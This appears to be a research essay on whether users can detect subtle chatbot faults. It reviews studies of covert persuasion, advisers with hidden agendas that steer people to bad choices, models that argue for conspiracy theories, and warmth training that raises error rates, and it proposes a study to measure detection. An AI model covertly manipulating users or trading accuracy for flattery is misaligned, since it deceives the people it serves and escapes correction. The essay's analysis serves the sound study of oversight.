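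The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with openly persuasive chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect may have been larger partly because it was more recent.

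The paper's abstract reports how much opinions changed, but not whether participants noticed what the chatbot was doing. The small effect doesn't show whether they did, because they may have missed the arguments or recognized and dismissed them.

It is doubtful that many users would have noticed. Someone who rarely discussed economic policy would have seen the arguments only a few times in eight weeks. A chatbot that objects to its user's opinion also looks candid, and people tired of flattery might even have thought it an improvement.

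Comparing screenshots might have misled them further. The chatbot opposed whatever each person already believed, so a supporter and an opponent of the policy would have seen it argue both sides, and might have concluded that it tended to play devil's advocate. A company or government trying to sway the public would presumably have its chatbot push everyone the same way. Users could expose that more easily, because the chatbot would keep agreeing with one side and objecting to the other, but only if political opponents shared their conversations with each other.

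The difficulty in correcting covert persuasion lies almost entirely in noticing it. Users who did discover it would probably have little trouble with the remaining steps, because the company would plainly be responsible and few people want a chatbot that secretly lobbies them.

### How often people suspect a hidden agenda

An experiment on personal advice did record participants' suspicion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult an AI adviser about three invented situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each had one good option and three bad ones. One group got a neutral adviser, a second got one secretly instructed to promote a particular bad option, and a third got one with the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

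According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), two AI advisers with hidden agendas raised the odds that people preferred a bad option roughly five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of their users still called them helpful. The journal PNAS published the final version of the study in September 2026.

Nobody asked participants whether the adviser had an ulterior motive, but some brought it up themselves:

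| Adviser | Suspicious users, financial decisions | Suspicious users, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden agenda | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden agenda and psychological tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Each group had only about 40 people. Going by the percentages, 23 of the 154 people whose adviser had a hidden agenda (15%) expressed suspicion, as did one of the 79 whose adviser was neutral. More might have done so if asked.

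The tactics did not reliably make the adviser more effective, but they seem to have made it more noticeable when money was involved. A manipulator who understood this would leave them out. Similarly, the April version of GPT-4o was cruder than the March version and drew more attention.

Fifteen per cent of users could be enough to get a disposition corrected, since far fewer than that complained publicly about ChatGPT in April 2025. But those users could find each other, whereas someone with a vague doubt about a fitness tracker has little to post. Tang and Shin (2026) raise the same concern about chatbots that work personalized, undisclosed advertising into their replies in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*.

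People whom a chatbot has misled may also think more highly of it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could raise belief as well as lower it. Compared with people who heard the case against the conspiracy, those who heard the case for it rated the model as more informative and collaborative and trusted AI more afterward. A company tracking these ratings would have seen higher scores when the model argued for the conspiracy.

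Knowing about persuasion doesn't necessarily stop it either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. That AI used facts, so a warning might still help against lies. But the result suggests that users who spot covert persuasion could complain about it and still be persuaded.

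### Warmth that users see and errors they don't

A fault is even harder to correct when it comes with something users like. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, to sound warmer. They used 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendlier style under instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

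Warmth training also made the models less accurate. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35% on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, disinformation and medicine, and the training added 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London.

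To check whether retraining alone caused the problem, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Four of the five warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests could have missed the problem too.

Users would have a hard time seeing it. The Oxford Internet Institute, where all three researchers work, gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might start by calling coughing "an interesting response". The person asking presumably doesn't know the answer, so they can judge only the friendly tone.

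Suppose a model's error rate rises from 20% to 27.4%. By a standard formula, a user would need to check about 500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference, and hardly any users will do that.

Pooling complaints would help less than it did with flattery, because the errors don't look alike. One user gets a wrong answer about medicine and another about the moon landing, and neither has reason to think the two errors share a cause. Both would probably blame the ordinary unreliability of chatbots. Anyone who did blame the warm style would face objections from users who value it, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o in August 2025.

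Users can't weigh warmth against accuracy if they see only the warmth. They might not have to choose, since Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. It is unknown whether that would preserve both qualities. The size of the problem in real products is also uncertain, because companies may use more sophisticated training and people may seldom combine sad confessions with factual questions. The researchers cite the April 2025 rollback as a sign that the trade-off already affects deployed chatbots, but the case is only loosely comparable because OpenAI traced that update's flattery to its mix of reward signals, not to training in a warm style.

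### When users may be wrong

Users also report changes that may not have happened. Late in 2023, many complained that GPT-4 had grown "lazy", saying it left gaps in code for them to fill in or told them to do parts of a task themselves. In early December, OpenAI replied on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any such change. It said that models can behave unpredictably and that it was looking into a fix. In a follow-up, it said the model had not changed itself, but that a difference in behavior might affect only some prompts and take customers and staff a long time to notice.

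The evidence is mixed on whether this was a false alarm, though people often remember it as one. OpenAI's reply ruled out a new model in late November, but left open that the update of 11 November, or an earlier one, had caused the trouble and users had taken weeks to notice. The following January, OpenAI released a GPT-4 model for developers that it said was meant to reduce laziness, which it would be unlikely to have done if the complaints had been imaginary. Users were probably right about the behaviour, though they may have been wrong about when it began. Some also got the cause wrong, speculating that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people slow down in December.

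Complaints can also spread by suggestion. People who have read that a chatbot is lazy will remember its next short answer and forget the long ones.

False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100 is with a chatbot that has a hidden agenda, and that people become suspicious at the rates Sabour and colleagues found. In 10,000 conversations, about 15 people would be suspicious with good reason, and about 125 would suspect an innocent chatbot. Only about one suspicion in nine would be correct. (The false-alarm rate comes from a single participant, so the true proportion could be very different.)

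A company would therefore be right to doubt any one of these reports, but a jump in the total is much better evidence. If an update gave every user a model with the hidden agenda, suspicions would rise from about 130 per 10,000 conversations to about 1,500. OpenAI had roughly this kind of evidence in April 2025, when complaints surged within two days of a release. A fault that builds up over several updates would produce no such jump, and the company could easily mistake the extra complaints for noise.

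### The cases nobody counts

The April episode shows that users can get a company to withdraw a model, but not how often they succeed, because it became famous as a case where they did. Suppose companies release 100 updates with a subtle fault, users notice ten of the faults, and the companies fix eight. The other 90 faults would leave no screenshots, apologies or news reports, so anyone who studied the known cases would conclude that users succeed 80% of the time, when the true figure is 8%.

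Some small successes also go uncounted, such as when a company drops a tiresome phrase after a few complaints, though these changes tend to appear in the release notes. There is no record of a fault that nobody noticed unless someone looks for it or admits to it.

Outside researchers secretly used AI accounts to debate users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The experiment became known through disclosure, and Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses them. Someone running the same operation for political or commercial reasons would have no reason to reveal it.

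The lack of known cases may also mean that there is little to find. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI persuades people better than human experts do in studies, but that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside them. The one-point effect that Velez and colleagues reported eight days later supports this view. But successful covert persuasion would also leave little evidence, so we can't tell from the lack of known cases whether the problem is rare or hidden.

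### How to measure what users catch

Researchers could measure the success rate by making the changes themselves. They would recruit volunteers who agree that their chatbot may change at some point over several months, but who aren't told when or how. Some would then get a slightly more flattering version. Others would get one that makes a few more factual errors, favours one brand or leans towards one side of a political question. Researchers would test each change at several strengths to find out how large it has to be before people notice it.

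A control group would keep the same model throughout, and its reports would give the rate of false alarms. Telling some of its members falsely that the model had been updated might also help, since that would show how many complaints an announcement alone can produce.

The researchers could measure each step separately. A button for reporting anything odd would record what volunteers notice without prompting, and a direct question at the end would identify those who noticed something but didn't report it. Giving only half the volunteers a shared forum would show how much comparing notes helps. Volunteers who reported a change would say what they thought had changed and why, and the researchers would compare their answers with the actual change. Finally, the researchers would reveal the change and ask whether people wanted to keep it.

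The number of volunteers needed depends on how often people notice the change. If 15% reported a real change and 1.3% a false one, about 60 people per group would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart. If only 3% reported the real change, each group would need roughly 1,100.

Volunteers who know that something may change will watch more closely than ordinary users, so the study would probably overestimate how much people catch. A negative result would therefore be more informative than a positive one, because if people who are looking for a change can't find it, others almost certainly won't. The researchers would also have to avoid the most dangerous traits, such as encouraging delusions. Sabour and colleagues screened out vulnerable people, used invented situations and explained everything afterwards, but a study of ordinary use couldn't use invented situations.

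OpenAI could run such a study with volunteers like those it planned to recruit for its "alpha" phase. Outsiders could too, since Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and ran their experiment for eight weeks. A similar experiment would need only a few more questions at the end to ask participants what they had noticed.
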